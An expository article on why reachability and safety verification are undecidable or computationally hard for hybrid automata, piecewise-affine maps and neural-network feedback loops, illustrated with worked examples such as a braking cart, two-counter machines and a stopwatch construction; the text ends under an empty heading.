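# Computational hardness and undecidability of reachability and safe-set problems

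## Safety as a reachability question, and what a hardness result says

Safety verification means showing that a system, such as a vehicle, a chemical plant or a computer program, never enters a state its designers want to rule out. Control theorists and computer scientists usually pose this as a reachability problem: given a system, a set of starting states and a set of target states, decide whether some trajectory leads from a starting state to a target state. If the target states are the ones to be ruled out, the system is safe exactly when no such trajectory exists.

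For many classes of system, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm answers this question correctly every time. One such class is hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes with continuously changing variables. For many other classes, an algorithm exists, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. Both kinds of theorem are called hardness results. Reading them correctly requires some vocabulary from control theory and the theory of computation.

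### States, trajectories and safe sets

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that describes everything relevant about its present condition. A car's state might be its position, heading and speed. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. In discrete time the rule is a function f that gives the next state from the current one, x(k+1) = f(x(k)); in continuous time it is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x). Many systems also have a control input u, a quantity such as braking force that a controller chooses at each moment within fixed limits, and f(x) then becomes f(x, u). A trajectory is the succession of states that the dynamics produce from one starting state. The reachable set contains every state that lies on some trajectory from the starting states.

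The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues call it the failure set in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). A system outside this set may still be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no driver can prevent the crash.

What does guarantee safety is invariance. An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, so if such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for all time. With a control input the requirement changes. In a controlled invariant set, from every state, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set; a bad choice of input may still lead out. (In continuous time, some input signal must keep the whole trajectory inside.)

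The maximal safe set is the largest controlled invariant set that avoids the unsafe set. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that a single largest one exists because the union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so the union of all those that avoid the unsafe set is itself such a set and contains all the others. For systems without inputs, the maximal safe set is the largest invariant set that avoids the unsafe set, and a lemma in *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) shows that a trajectory stays out of the unsafe set forever exactly when it starts in this set. Given the maximal safe set, one can therefore answer the safety question for any starting state by checking whether the state belongs to the set.

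### A cart that can be solved exactly

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) illustrates these sets with a robot driving towards a wall. Suppose the robot is d metres from the wall, approaching at v m/s, and can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². The unsafe set is d < 0, so touching the wall at zero speed still counts as safe. The robot needs v²/(2a) metres to stop under full braking, so while approaching it is safe exactly when v² ≤ 2ad. At 9 metres the limit is 6 m/s, and a robot at that speed stops just at the wall after three seconds. At 7 m/s it would need 12.25 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 3.6 m/s even under full braking.

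The quantity h = 2ad − v² shows why the inequality describes the maximal safe set, and not merely a safe one. The distance d shrinks at rate v, so if the cart brakes with strength b ≤ a, h changes at the rate −2v(a − b). Under full braking this rate is zero, so a cart that begins with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 until it stops. Any weaker braking makes h fall. A cart with h < 0 therefore cannot increase h while it is still approaching the wall. Since h equals 2ad when the speed is zero, that cart can stop only where d < 0, beyond the wall.

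The function h is an example of a certificate, an object whose checkable conditions imply safety. Wang and colleagues explain that checking safety from the definition requires reasoning over all possible trajectories, and that a certificate replaces this with a condition on individual states. If h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary h = 0, then by Nagumo's theorem it is enough to check that at each boundary point some allowed input keeps h from decreasing, as full braking does.

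The cart was easy because its state has only two numbers, the best action is known in advance, and the motion under that action has a formula. Knowing the best action means that we need to check only one braking pattern instead of infinitely many. From 9 metres, the distance after t seconds of full braking is 9 − vt + t², so the safety claim is "for every t, 9 − vt + t² ≥ 0". (The formula holds only until the cart stops, but its smallest value occurs at that moment.) School algebra reduces this claim to v² ≤ 36, which we can check without considering every t.

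That last step works for much more than carts. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, recall Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg's result that an algorithm can decide whether any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers is true, even if it begins with "for all" and "there exists". For m polynomials of degree at most r in n variables, the method they quote for deciding whether a solution exists takes about m^(n+1) · r^O(n) arithmetic operations, a number that grows exponentially with n.

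The cart also brakes only once. Suppose instead that after every stop some mechanism sends it off again, with a speed and position that depend on where it stopped. Each round still has its formula, but there may be no single formula for all the rounds together. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, also trace the difficulty to unbounded repetition, along with continuous motion. In their logic for hybrid systems, an algorithm handles the real arithmetic.

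### Decision problems that no algorithm solves

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, called instances. For example, "Is this cart, at this distance and speed, safe?" is an instance of the cart problem. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out, and it solves a decision problem only if it halts with the right answer on every instance. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it. As far as anyone knows, whether a problem is undecidable does not depend on the choice of computer. Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that all reasonable models of digital computation proposed so far can solve the same problems. The claim that this holds for all reasonable models, known as the Church–Turing thesis, is not a theorem because nobody has a precise definition of "all reasonable models".

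The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. To see why, suppose a program H always gave the correct output. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "yes" and stopping if H outputs "no". When D is run on its own text, it halts if H outputs that it does not, and runs forever if H outputs that it halts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

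Further undecidability proofs usually replace this trick with a reduction, which translates one problem into another to show that the second is at least as hard. If a mechanical procedure can translate every instance of the halting problem into a reachability question with the same answer, then an algorithm for reachability would yield one for halting. The translation must go from the problem already known to be hard to the one under study, and this direction is easy to get backwards.

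Ordinary programs are awkward to translate into the motion of a physical system, so many proofs start from a much barer computer, the two-counter machine. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define it as follows. The machine has two counters, c₀ and c₁, each holding a natural number, and a program with lines numbered from 0 to k − 1, the last of which is STOP. Every other line holds one of these instructions:

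- INC(i): add one to counter i and go to the next line.
- DEC(i): subtract one from counter i, or leave it at zero if it is zero, and go to the next line.
- JZ(i, ℓ): if counter i is zero, jump to line ℓ; otherwise go to the next line.

A configuration (ℓ, c₀, c₁) records the current line and the two counter values, and the run starts at (0, 0, 0). Here is a small program:

```
0: INC(0)
1: INC(0)
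2: JZ(0, 5)
3: DEC(0)
4: JZ(1, 2)
5: STOP
```

The machine counts up to two and then back down. Since counter 1 is always zero, line 4 always jumps back to line 2, and the run reaches STOP after nine steps. Changing line 3 to INC(0) makes counter 0 grow without bound, so the machine never stops.

Whether a given two-counter machine ever stops is undecidable, despite the machine's simplicity. Two counters suffice because one can store a whole list of numbers as a single number, for instance 2^p · 3^q · 5^r, while the other serves as scratch space for multiplying and dividing. This is extremely slow, but speed doesn't affect whether the machine ever stops.

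The machine is already a dynamical system. Its state is a point with three whole-number coordinates, and its dynamics add one, subtract one or test for zero. If the unsafe set consists of the configurations on the STOP line, the machine is unsafe exactly when it halts. Since halting is undecidable, safety is also undecidable for any class of systems whose dynamics can imitate these operations with no limit on the size of the counters.

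### Proving a system unsafe and proving it safe

The halting problem is semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm confirms every yes instance in finite time but may run forever on no instances. Running a machine long enough shows that it halts, if it does, but if it never halts, running it cannot confirm this.

Reachability often has the same structure. A single finite trajectory that ends in the unsafe set proves a system unsafe, and anyone can check it by recomputing each step. Safety is a claim about all trajectories for all time, so no number of simulations that avoid the unsafe set can prove it. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, presents reachability computation as a technique that can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations. The hardness results concern how often it can do so.

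*Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems* notes that if both reachability and its opposite, avoidance, have semi-decision procedures, then reachability is decidable, because an algorithm can run the two side by side until one finishes. So if reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable for a class of systems, safety is not semi-decidable for that class. No algorithm can confirm every safe system in the class, however long it runs. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, states that reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable for dynamical systems in general, even when their dynamics are computable.

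Unsafety is semi-decidable only under some conditions. In the simplest favourable case, there is a single starting state, time is discrete, and a computer can evaluate the dynamics exactly, say on rational numbers, and test exactly whether a state is unsafe. An algorithm can then compute the states in order and test each one. This procedure fails with infinitely many starting states, as Schilling and Zimmermann observe, because it cannot try them all. It works again if the computer can calculate the next states for the entire set at once. The networks they study use units that output max(0, z), so they turn a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces, into finitely many polyhedra. If the rest of the control loop has the same property, an algorithm can compute the set of states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, and test each set.

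When numbers are known only approximately, confirming that a system enters an unsafe set can depend on whether the set includes its boundary. A sufficiently accurate calculation can confirm x > 0 whenever it is true, because the state is then some distance from zero, but it can never confirm x ≥ 0 for a state exactly at zero. *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2007) shows that an algorithm given approximations that improve without limit can confirm entry if the unsafe set is open, meaning that it excludes its boundary, and the dynamics are suitably continuous. Abou El Wafa and Platzer obtain a similar result for hybrid systems with polynomial differential equations. In a fragment of their logic that essentially requires strict inequalities, every true reachability claim has a formal proof, even when the system runs for an unbounded time, so a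 search through all proofs eventually finds it.

The result cannot extend to safety claims about loops. A loop that starts at x = 0 and keeps adding one visits every natural number, so the claim "this loop never reaches a bad state" can be equivalent to "no natural number has this property". By Yuri Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem, no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and none can confirm every equation that lacks one.

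The same asymmetry appears in computing safe sets. The usual way to compute the maximal safe set starts with V₀, the set of all states outside the unsafe set. It then keeps the states in V₀ from which some input leads back into V₀, which gives V₁, and repeats. After k rounds, V(k) contains the states from which a controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set for at least k steps. If two successive sets coincide, the procedure stops, and the result is the maximal safe set. They may never coincide, in which case the procedure runs forever.

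For example, suppose the rule is x(k+1) = 2x(k) and every state beyond −1 or 1 is unsafe. The set V(k) is then the interval from −1/2^k to 1/2^k, which keeps shrinking towards zero, the only safe state. The procedure discards the state 0.001 in round ten. It never discards zero, but it also never establishes in a finite number of rounds that zero is safe, although simple algebra shows this immediately.

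Collins proves more generally that, under suitable conditions on the sets and the dynamics, an algorithm can compute approximations that converge to the reachable set from inside and to the maximal safe set from outside. In general, it cannot do so for the reachable set from outside or the maximal safe set from inside. This impossibility result assumes that the algorithm has only approximations of the system. An exact description, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, may allow more, as it did for the cart.

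### How the cost grows

For decidable problems, the question becomes how long an algorithm takes to solve them. Complexity theorists measure the size of an instance by the number of bits needed to write it down, and an algorithm's running time by its worst case, the longest it takes on any instance of a given size. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the size. Blondel and Tsitsiklis admit that focusing on the worst case is not fully satisfactory, since an algorithm may be slow on only a few pathological instances. But taking an average requires deciding which instances are typical, which is often hard to do sensibly.

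The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this system reach the unsafe set within 100 steps?" is a natural candidate, with the trajectory as the proof. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have such proofs, so it includes "is this system safe for 100 steps?" if the reachability question is in NP. Complexity theorists also call these short proofs certificates, which makes them easy to confuse with safety certificates. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that their safety certificates need not be efficient to check.

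NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that every problem in NP reduces to them in polynomial time. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP in the same sense. Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether some input in a given region makes one pass of a network produce an output in a given bad region. It is NP-complete for the max(0, z) networks above. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would make P equal to NP. The conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

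PSPACE contains NP and is believed to be larger. It is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Some reachability problems fit this description well, such as those for a system of n on-off switches with a fixed, easily computed rule that gives their next positions. The system has 2^n states, so a trajectory can take nearly 2^n steps to reach the unsafe set. But a program that follows the trajectory needs to store only the current positions and a step counter of roughly n bits. If the trajectory has not reached the unsafe set after 2^n steps, the states have begun to repeat and the system is safe. The program always gives an answer and uses little memory, but for n = 100 it may not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

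### A class of systems or one system

People confuse three questions about safety: whether any algorithm can decide it for every system in a class, whether a fast algorithm can, and whether a particular system has a proof of safety. An undecidability theorem shows only that no algorithm works for the whole class. It cannot apply to one system with one starting state, because a single yes-or-no question always has a trivial algorithm. Either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

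An algorithm can always answer and still be too slow to be useful, as the one for the switches is for large n. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method is correct on every instance of such a problem, but Blondel and Tsitsiklis warn against concluding more. Practitioners routinely solve many NP-hard problems, exactly or approximately, with methods that take exponential time in the worst case but run fairly fast on many instances that matter.

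A system can have a short safety proof even if no algorithm decides safety for its class. The six-line program with line 3 changed to INC(0) is an example, and the proof that it never stops takes only a few lines. The proof uses the set S of configurations in which the line number is at most 4, counter 1 is zero, and counter 0 is at least one unless the line number is 0. S contains the starting configuration, every instruction leads from a configuration in S to another in S, and no configuration in S is on the STOP line. S is therefore an invariant set that avoids the unsafe set, so the program is safe.

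Not every safe machine has such a proof in a given formal system. If a system of axioms proved only true statements and contained a proof for every machine that never stops, one could decide halting by running the machine while searching through the proofs. Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness gives an explicit example of a safe machine without such a proof. A machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms never stops if the axioms are consistent, but in any standard, sufficiently strong system, consistent axioms cannot prove that it never stops. An engineer's controller may look nothing like that machine. Blanc notes that even where reachability is undecidable in general, one can still certify, for a subclass of systems, whether they reach a given set of states.

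## Undecidable reachability in hybrid systems, and where the border lies

Five clocks and one timer that can pause are enough for a hybrid system to simulate any two-counter machine. Because the halting problem for these machines is undecidable, no algorithm can decide reachability for every such system. An algorithm does exist for systems made only of clocks, and it extends to many systems whose variables change at uncertain rates. A single feature often separates the decidable cases from the undecidable ones, such as whether a variable keeps its value when its rate of change switches.

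### Modes, flows, guards and resets

The standard formal model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. Asarin, Mysore and colleagues (2011), in *Low Dimensional Hybrid Systems*, describe it as a directed graph of discrete modes together with several real-valued variables. Each mode has a flow, the differential equation that the variables obey there, and a staying condition, which limits the variables' values while the system remains in the mode. (Many papers call this condition an "invariant", but it is not an invariant set.) Each edge has a guard, the condition under which the system may jump along it, and a reset, the change that the jump makes to the variables. A trajectory alternates between flowing and jumping instantly.

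Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) give the example of a water tank in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* The water level x rises at 1 to 3 cm/s or falls at 2 to 4 cm/s, depending on the position of a valve, and the rate may vary within those limits. Suppose a controller tells the valve to switch when the level reaches 80 cm on the way up or 20 cm on the way down, and the valve takes up to two seconds to respond. A clock y, which always runs at rate 1, measures the delay.

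| Mode | Rate of x (cm/s) | Staying condition | Guard and reset on leaving | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 1 to 3 | x ≤ 80 | x = 80; set y to 0 | Valve closing |
| Valve closing | 1 to 3 | y ≤ 2 | no guard, no reset | Draining |
| Draining | −4 to −2 | x ≥ 20 | x = 20; set y to 0 | Valve opening |
| Valve opening | −4 to −2 | y ≤ 2 | no guard, no reset | Filling |

If the tank overflows at 90 cm and starts half full, it is safe, because the level can rise at most 6 cm while the valve closes. A single starting state has many possible trajectories because the rates and delays can vary. The reachability problem is to decide whether at least one of them ends in the target set.

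### Clocks alone

Every variable in a timed automaton is a clock that runs at rate 1 in every mode. Guards compare clocks only with rational constants, and a jump either resets a clock to zero or leaves it unchanged. Alur and Dill (1994) introduced this model in *A theory of timed automata* to express timing requirements, such as the requirement that a channel pass on each message between 3 and 5 time units after receiving it. They also proved that an algorithm can analyse the model, even though a single clock has infinitely many possible values.

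Their proof shows that only finitely many distinctions between clock values matter. Multiplying all the constants by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers, so a guard can test only whether a clock is below, at or above some whole number. What can happen next depends only on the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. The order determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, clock y reaches 1 before x does, and the same holds for x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, so these two states allow the same sequences of jumps. When a clock is above the largest constant in its guards, its exact value does not matter.

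Alur and Dill call the resulting groups of clock values clock regions. Two clocks whose largest constants are 2 and 1 have 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. The algorithm builds a finite graph in which each node is a pair of a mode and a region, draws an edge wherever a jump after some delay leads from one node to another, and searches for a path to the target.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but, as with the on-off switches earlier, a search needs to store only its current position. Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. Alur and Dill prove the lower bound by using a timed automaton to simulate a Turing machine (a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) whose tape is no longer than its input. The time since a clock's last reset records the symbol in one cell. The problem is just as hard if time advances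 in whole steps, so the hardness does not come from the clocks being real-valued.

### Variables that drift

The tank's level changes at an uncertain rate, so the tank is not a timed automaton but belongs to the larger class of rectangular automata. In a rectangular automaton, each mode limits each variable's rate to a fixed interval, and guards and resets also treat each variable separately. The automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's interval of rates also gives that variable a new value from some fixed interval. The tank is not initialized, because when the valve switches, the water starts to fall instead of rise but its level stays the same at that moment.

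Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability for initialized rectangular automata is PSPACE-complete by translating them into timed automata. The translation first replaces each variable with two, which follow its lowest and highest possible values. If x rises at 1 to 3 cm/s, the lower bound rises at 1 and the upper bound at 3. Dividing each moving bound by its rate then gives a variable that runs at rate 1. If a jump changes a variable's rate, it also sets the bounds to known constants, so their rescaled values are known too. A bound that stands still must have stopped at one of finitely many constants, which the automaton can record in its mode. This leaves only clocks, at most 2n + 1 for n original variables.

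We can make the tank fit this class by adding trajectories. When the valve finishes closing, the level is somewhere between 80 and 86 cm, so we let the jump set it to any value in that interval, and do the same between 12 and 20 cm at the bottom. The new automaton is initialized and has every trajectory of the old one, plus some that no real tank would follow. If it never overflows, neither does the tank. If it does overflow, the tank may still be safe, because the overflow may occur only on added trajectories. Henzinger and colleagues note that initialized rectangular automata can approximate much more general hybrid systems in this way, as closely as one likes.

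### Why one stopwatch is enough

A stopwatch is a clock that can stop and later continue from the same value. Adding a single stopwatch to timed automata makes reachability undecidable, a result announced in the conference version of *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995). The proof translates any two-counter machine into an automaton in which one mode is reachable exactly when the machine halts.

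Two clocks, c and d, store the counters. The clock value 2^(1−n) represents the counter value n, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Subtracting one from a counter doubles the clock value, and adding one halves it. Because clocks never stop, the automaton first needs a way to preserve a stored value.

It does this in rounds of four time units. Another clock, a, marks the rounds by resetting to zero whenever it reaches 4, and c and d also reset to zero at 4. If c equals x at the start of a round, it reaches 4 after 4 − x time units, resets, and runs for the remaining x units, so it ends the round at x again. The automaton can copy this value to another variable by setting that variable to zero when c resets, so that it also ends the round at x.

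To double c, the automaton uses the stopwatch z for three rounds. Suppose the counter is 2, so that c starts at 0.5:

1. Both c and z run. After 3.5 time units c reaches 4, and the automaton sets c and z to zero. At the end of the round both equal 0.5.
2. The stopwatch stands still at 0.5 until c reaches 4, again after 3.5 units. It then runs for the remaining 0.5 units and ends at 1.
3. The stopwatch keeps running from 1 and reaches 4 after three units. The automaton sets c to zero at that moment, so c ends the round at 1.

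The clock now holds 1, which represents the counter value 1. Meanwhile d has restarted once in each round and kept its value. Only the second round requires a stopwatch, because z must hold one copy of x until it starts adding another.

The automaton halves the value of c by guessing and checking. During one round it may set a spare clock b to zero at any moment, so b can end the round at any value between 0 and 4. The automaton then stores twice that value in another spare clock, b′, using the doubling procedure, and requires b′ and c to reach 4 at the same instant. If they do, b was exactly half of c, and the automaton copies b into c. Otherwise no jump is available and the trajectory gets stuck. Almost every choice of b gets stuck, but reachability requires only that some trajectory reach the target.

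The zero test is the easiest part, because c equals 2 at the start of a round if the counter is zero and is at most 1 otherwise, so two guards can distinguish the cases. Each line of the program becomes a small group of modes, and the exit from one group leads into the group for the next line. Mitra describes this translation as a compiler in *Reachability analysis*. The mode for the STOP line is reachable exactly when the machine halts.

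No variable in this construction exceeds 4. The unlimited counters fit into a bounded space because the encoding relies on unlimited precision. For example, distinguishing a counter value of 100 from 101 requires distinguishing 2^(−99) from 2^(−100). No physical timer could do this, but that doesn't settle whether noise makes the problem decidable.

Henzinger and colleagues prove the theorem for a variable with any two different rational rates, not just for stopwatches. With rates 2 and 1, no guessing is necessary, because copying c into z at rate 2 and back at rate 1 doubles c, and swapping the rates halves it. The water level in the tank also changes at different rates in different modes and keeps its value when the mode switches. The tank is still easy to verify, as the 86 cm bound shows, but no algorithm can verify every uninitialized rectangular automaton.

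Even with initialization, reachability is undecidable if guards may compare variables with one another and just one variable runs at a constant rate other than 1. It remains decidable if the comparisons are only between ordinary clocks. The 1995 abstract called the result "the precise boundary" between decidable and undecidable, while the 1998 version has only "a boundary". The weaker wording was the better choice, because Miller, in *Decidability and Complexity Results for Timed Automata and Semi-linear Hybrid Automata*, found a larger decidable class by running simple automata side by side and letting them interact only through their discrete jumps.

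Reachability is still semi-decidable for uninitialized rectangular automata, because a program can compute the reachable states step by step. HyTech, a verification tool that works this way, has verified a communication protocol from Philips audio equipment. Safety is not even semi-decidable for this class, by the argument given earlier.

### From two dimensions to three

The stopwatch proof uses six continuous variables and jumps that reset them. Piecewise-constant-derivative (PCD) systems have no resets. They divide space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and a point moves through each region at a constant velocity, so every trajectory is continuous and made of straight segments. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli give an algorithm for reachability in two dimensions and prove that none exists in three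 or more.

Reachability is easier in the plane because a trajectory cannot cross its own path without repeating it. If it keeps hitting boundaries, it must eventually follow a closed loop or spiral inwards or outwards, crossing the same edges in the same order. A point at position x on one edge reaches the next edge at position ax + b, for some constants a and b, and the change in position over a full turn has the same form. An algorithm can therefore calculate where the spiral leads without following every turn. Asarin, Schneider and Yovine extended the method to planar systems in which the velocity may vary within each region. In three dimensions a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path, so it need not settle into a repeating pattern.

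Reachability for higher-dimensional PCD systems can be harder than the halting problem. A point may cross infinitely many boundaries in a finite time, as Achilles does in Zeno's paradox when he catches the tortoise. A program that simulates the crossings one by one would never get past that moment, so it could fail to confirm that the system reaches a target. Asarin and Maler show in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy* that reachability for these systems can encode membership in any set of whole numbers definable by a formula of arithmetic, however many times the formula alternates between "for all" and "there exists".

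### The cases still open

For some classes of hybrid systems between the plane and three-dimensional space, no one has proved reachability either decidable or undecidable. For many of these classes, the question reduces to a problem about piecewise affine maps of one variable. Such a map divides the line into finitely many intervals and applies a rule of the form ax + b on each. The problem is to decide, given a map and two rational numbers s and t, whether applying the map repeatedly to s ever produces t.

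Reachability is easy to decide for the tent map, which sends x to 2x below 1/2 and to 2 − 2x from 1/2 to 1. Starting from 1/5, it gives 2/5, 4/5, 2/5 and so on, so it never reaches 3/5. From any rational starting point, the denominator cannot grow, so the values eventually repeat. This argument fails when the slopes are fractions, because the denominators can then grow without limit.

With a single affine rule, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in any number of dimensions. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) reports that the problem is already open with two pieces on the line, and undecidable in the plane. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) calls the two-interval case one of the most basic open problems in the theory of dynamical systems. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) links the general one-dimensional problem to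 another open question, whether some infinite sequence of payoffs has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. If that question is undecidable, so is reachability for one-dimensional piecewise affine maps. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) still counted low-dimensional piecewise affine maps as a source of "stubborn open problems". Neural networks with max(0, z) units compute maps of this kind, so the same border matters for them.

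A planar hybrid system can simulate a one-dimensional map f. A point rises through a horizontal strip, and when it reaches the top at position x, a jump returns it to the bottom at position f(x). Asarin and colleagues also prove a converse, that one-dimensional maps can simulate bounded planar systems whose jumps apply affine rules, so an algorithm for reachability in either class would solve it in the other. They use similar translations to locate several other classes. Sandler and Tveretina later settled part of one open case in *Deciding Reachability for Piecewise Constant Derivative Systems on Orientable Manifolds*.

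| Class of system | Reachability |
|---|---|
| PCD systems in the plane | decidable |
| PCD systems on a sphere, a torus or a similar two-sided closed surface, if trajectories never merge or split | decidable |
| PCD systems on surfaces in general | open |
| Piecewise affine maps on the line | open |
| Planar PCD systems with jumps that shift the point by a fixed amount | open, and at least as hard as bounded piecewise affine maps on the line |
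| Planar PCD systems with affine jumps and one added counter | undecidable |
| Piecewise affine maps in the plane | undecidable |
| PCD systems in three dimensions | undecidable |

The exact position of the border may matter more to mathematicians than to engineers. Maler, who helped prove the three-dimensional result, later judged this line of research "not very applicable outside the paper industry" in the slides *reachability for continuous and hybrid systems*, and turned to approximating the reachable states of differential equations.

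### Turing machines in smooth motion

Smooth systems can also be undecidable, although the examples so far have all had sharp switches between modes or regions. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a particle moving in a three-dimensional potential, where forces vary smoothly with position, can be equivalent to a Turing machine. This is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, in which long-term prediction fails because small errors in the measured starting state grow quickly. In Moore's systems, virtually every question about long-term behaviour is undecidable even when the starting state is known exactly.

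Such constructions store a machine's whole tape in the digits of two numbers. The number x contains the symbols to the left of the reading head, nearest first, and y contains the symbol under the head followed by those to its right. With x = 0.21 and y = 0.122, the head is reading a 1. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, x becomes 0.221 and y becomes 0.22. To get these values, we add the new symbol to x and divide by ten, and we multiply y by ten and subtract the old symbol. Adding a whole number to x can record which instruction comes next. Each step of the machine is then an affine rule on one of finitely many rectangles, so reachability is undecidable for piecewise affine maps in the plane.

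A third dimension can turn the map into continuous motion. The flow carries each point out of the plane and returns it to where the map would have sent it. Two trajectories of a smooth flow cannot merge, so the machine must be reversible: each configuration has at most one predecessor. Reversible Turing machines can still compute everything that ordinary ones can. The encoding doesn't use every digit, which leaves gaps between the rectangles where the flow can change smoothly. Moore developed this theory further in 1991 under the name "generalized shifts".

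Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu showed in 2008 that equations of a more familiar form, differential equations with only polynomials on the right-hand side, can also simulate any Turing machine. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which the path of a drifting particle simulates any Turing machine. Miranda and Isaac Ramos showed in 2025 that a ball bouncing around a two-dimensional billiard table can do the same. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that physicists are connecting undecidability with a growing number of physical systems.

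In the fluid example, a single fixed flow is enough to make reachability undecidable. The flow can imitate a universal machine, which runs any program written on its tape, and the particle's starting point encodes the program. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle ever enters a certain region, although a simulation can approximate its position at any given time. The mathematicians designed the flow for this purpose, on a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they adapted to it. Their theorem proves that the equations of fluid motion permit such behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect it in a typical pipe or river.

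### What o-minimal systems forbid

Reachability can be decidable even when the dynamics are nonlinear. In 2000, Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry introduced o-minimal hybrid systems, which may have curved flows and guards. In logic, a family of sets and functions is o-minimal if every subset of the line it can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials generate such a family, but a spiral cannot belong to one because it can cross a straight line at infinitely many separate points.

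The more severe restriction is that every jump must give all the continuous variables new values from a fixed set, whatever their values were before. The variables therefore cannot carry a counter's value from one mode to the next, as the clocks c and d did in the stopwatch proof. To analyse such a system, one only has to determine, for each way of entering a mode, which guards a trajectory can reach from there. There are finitely many cases, and if polynomials describe the sets and the motion over time, Tarski and Seidenberg's algorithm decides each one. Sandler and Tveretina list o-minimal systems beside initialized rectangular automata as standard examples of decidable classes.

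Miller shows that reachability becomes undecidable if these classes are combined to allow both clocks that survive jumps and guards defined by polynomials. This holds even for ordinary clocks, because polynomial equations can define irrational constants such as √2. A clock can store a counter value n as the fractional part of n√2, which is different for every n. To add one, the automaton waits √2 time units and resets the clock to zero whenever it reaches 1. To subtract one, it waits 3 − √2 units instead. The clock for the other counter is reset once during the wait, on reaching √2 or 3 − √2, and so ends where it began. Three clocks are enough to simulate a two-counter machine, and none of them stops or changes speed. Alur and Dill's region construction does not apply, because it begins by multiplying all the constants by a common denominator, and 1 and √2 do not have one.

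## Undecidable reachability when the dynamics are a neural network

A neural network with only three inputs and three outputs can compute one step of any two-counter machine. Repeatedly feeding the outputs back in as inputs simulates the machine's whole run, so no algorithm can decide reachability for all such feedback loops. The proofs resemble those for hybrid systems, but are complicated by the fact that a network's output varies continuously with its input, so the network cannot switch abruptly between rules as a hybrid automaton does when it jumps.

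### Networks in a loop

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers before the last one are hidden layers, and the width of a network is the number of units in its widest hidden layer. Every ReLU unit outputs either zero or z. Across inputs for which the same units output zero, the whole network is a single affine function, so a ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine map.

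An iterated network takes its own output as its next input. Engineers create one when they train a network N to predict a system's next state from its current state, then apply N to its own outputs to predict later states, so that x(k+1) = N(x(k)).

A neural controller also runs in a loop. Schilling (2023), in *Reachability for neural-network control systems*, gives the example of a car that must reach the top of a mountain. The network takes the car's position p and velocity v and outputs a control input u. The next velocity is v + (u − 1)F − g·cos(3p), where F and g are constants for the engine and gravity, and the next position is p plus the new velocity. The new position and velocity then go back into the network. If a trained ReLU network replaced these two equations, the loop would be one larger ReLU network applied repeatedly.

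### The first universal networks

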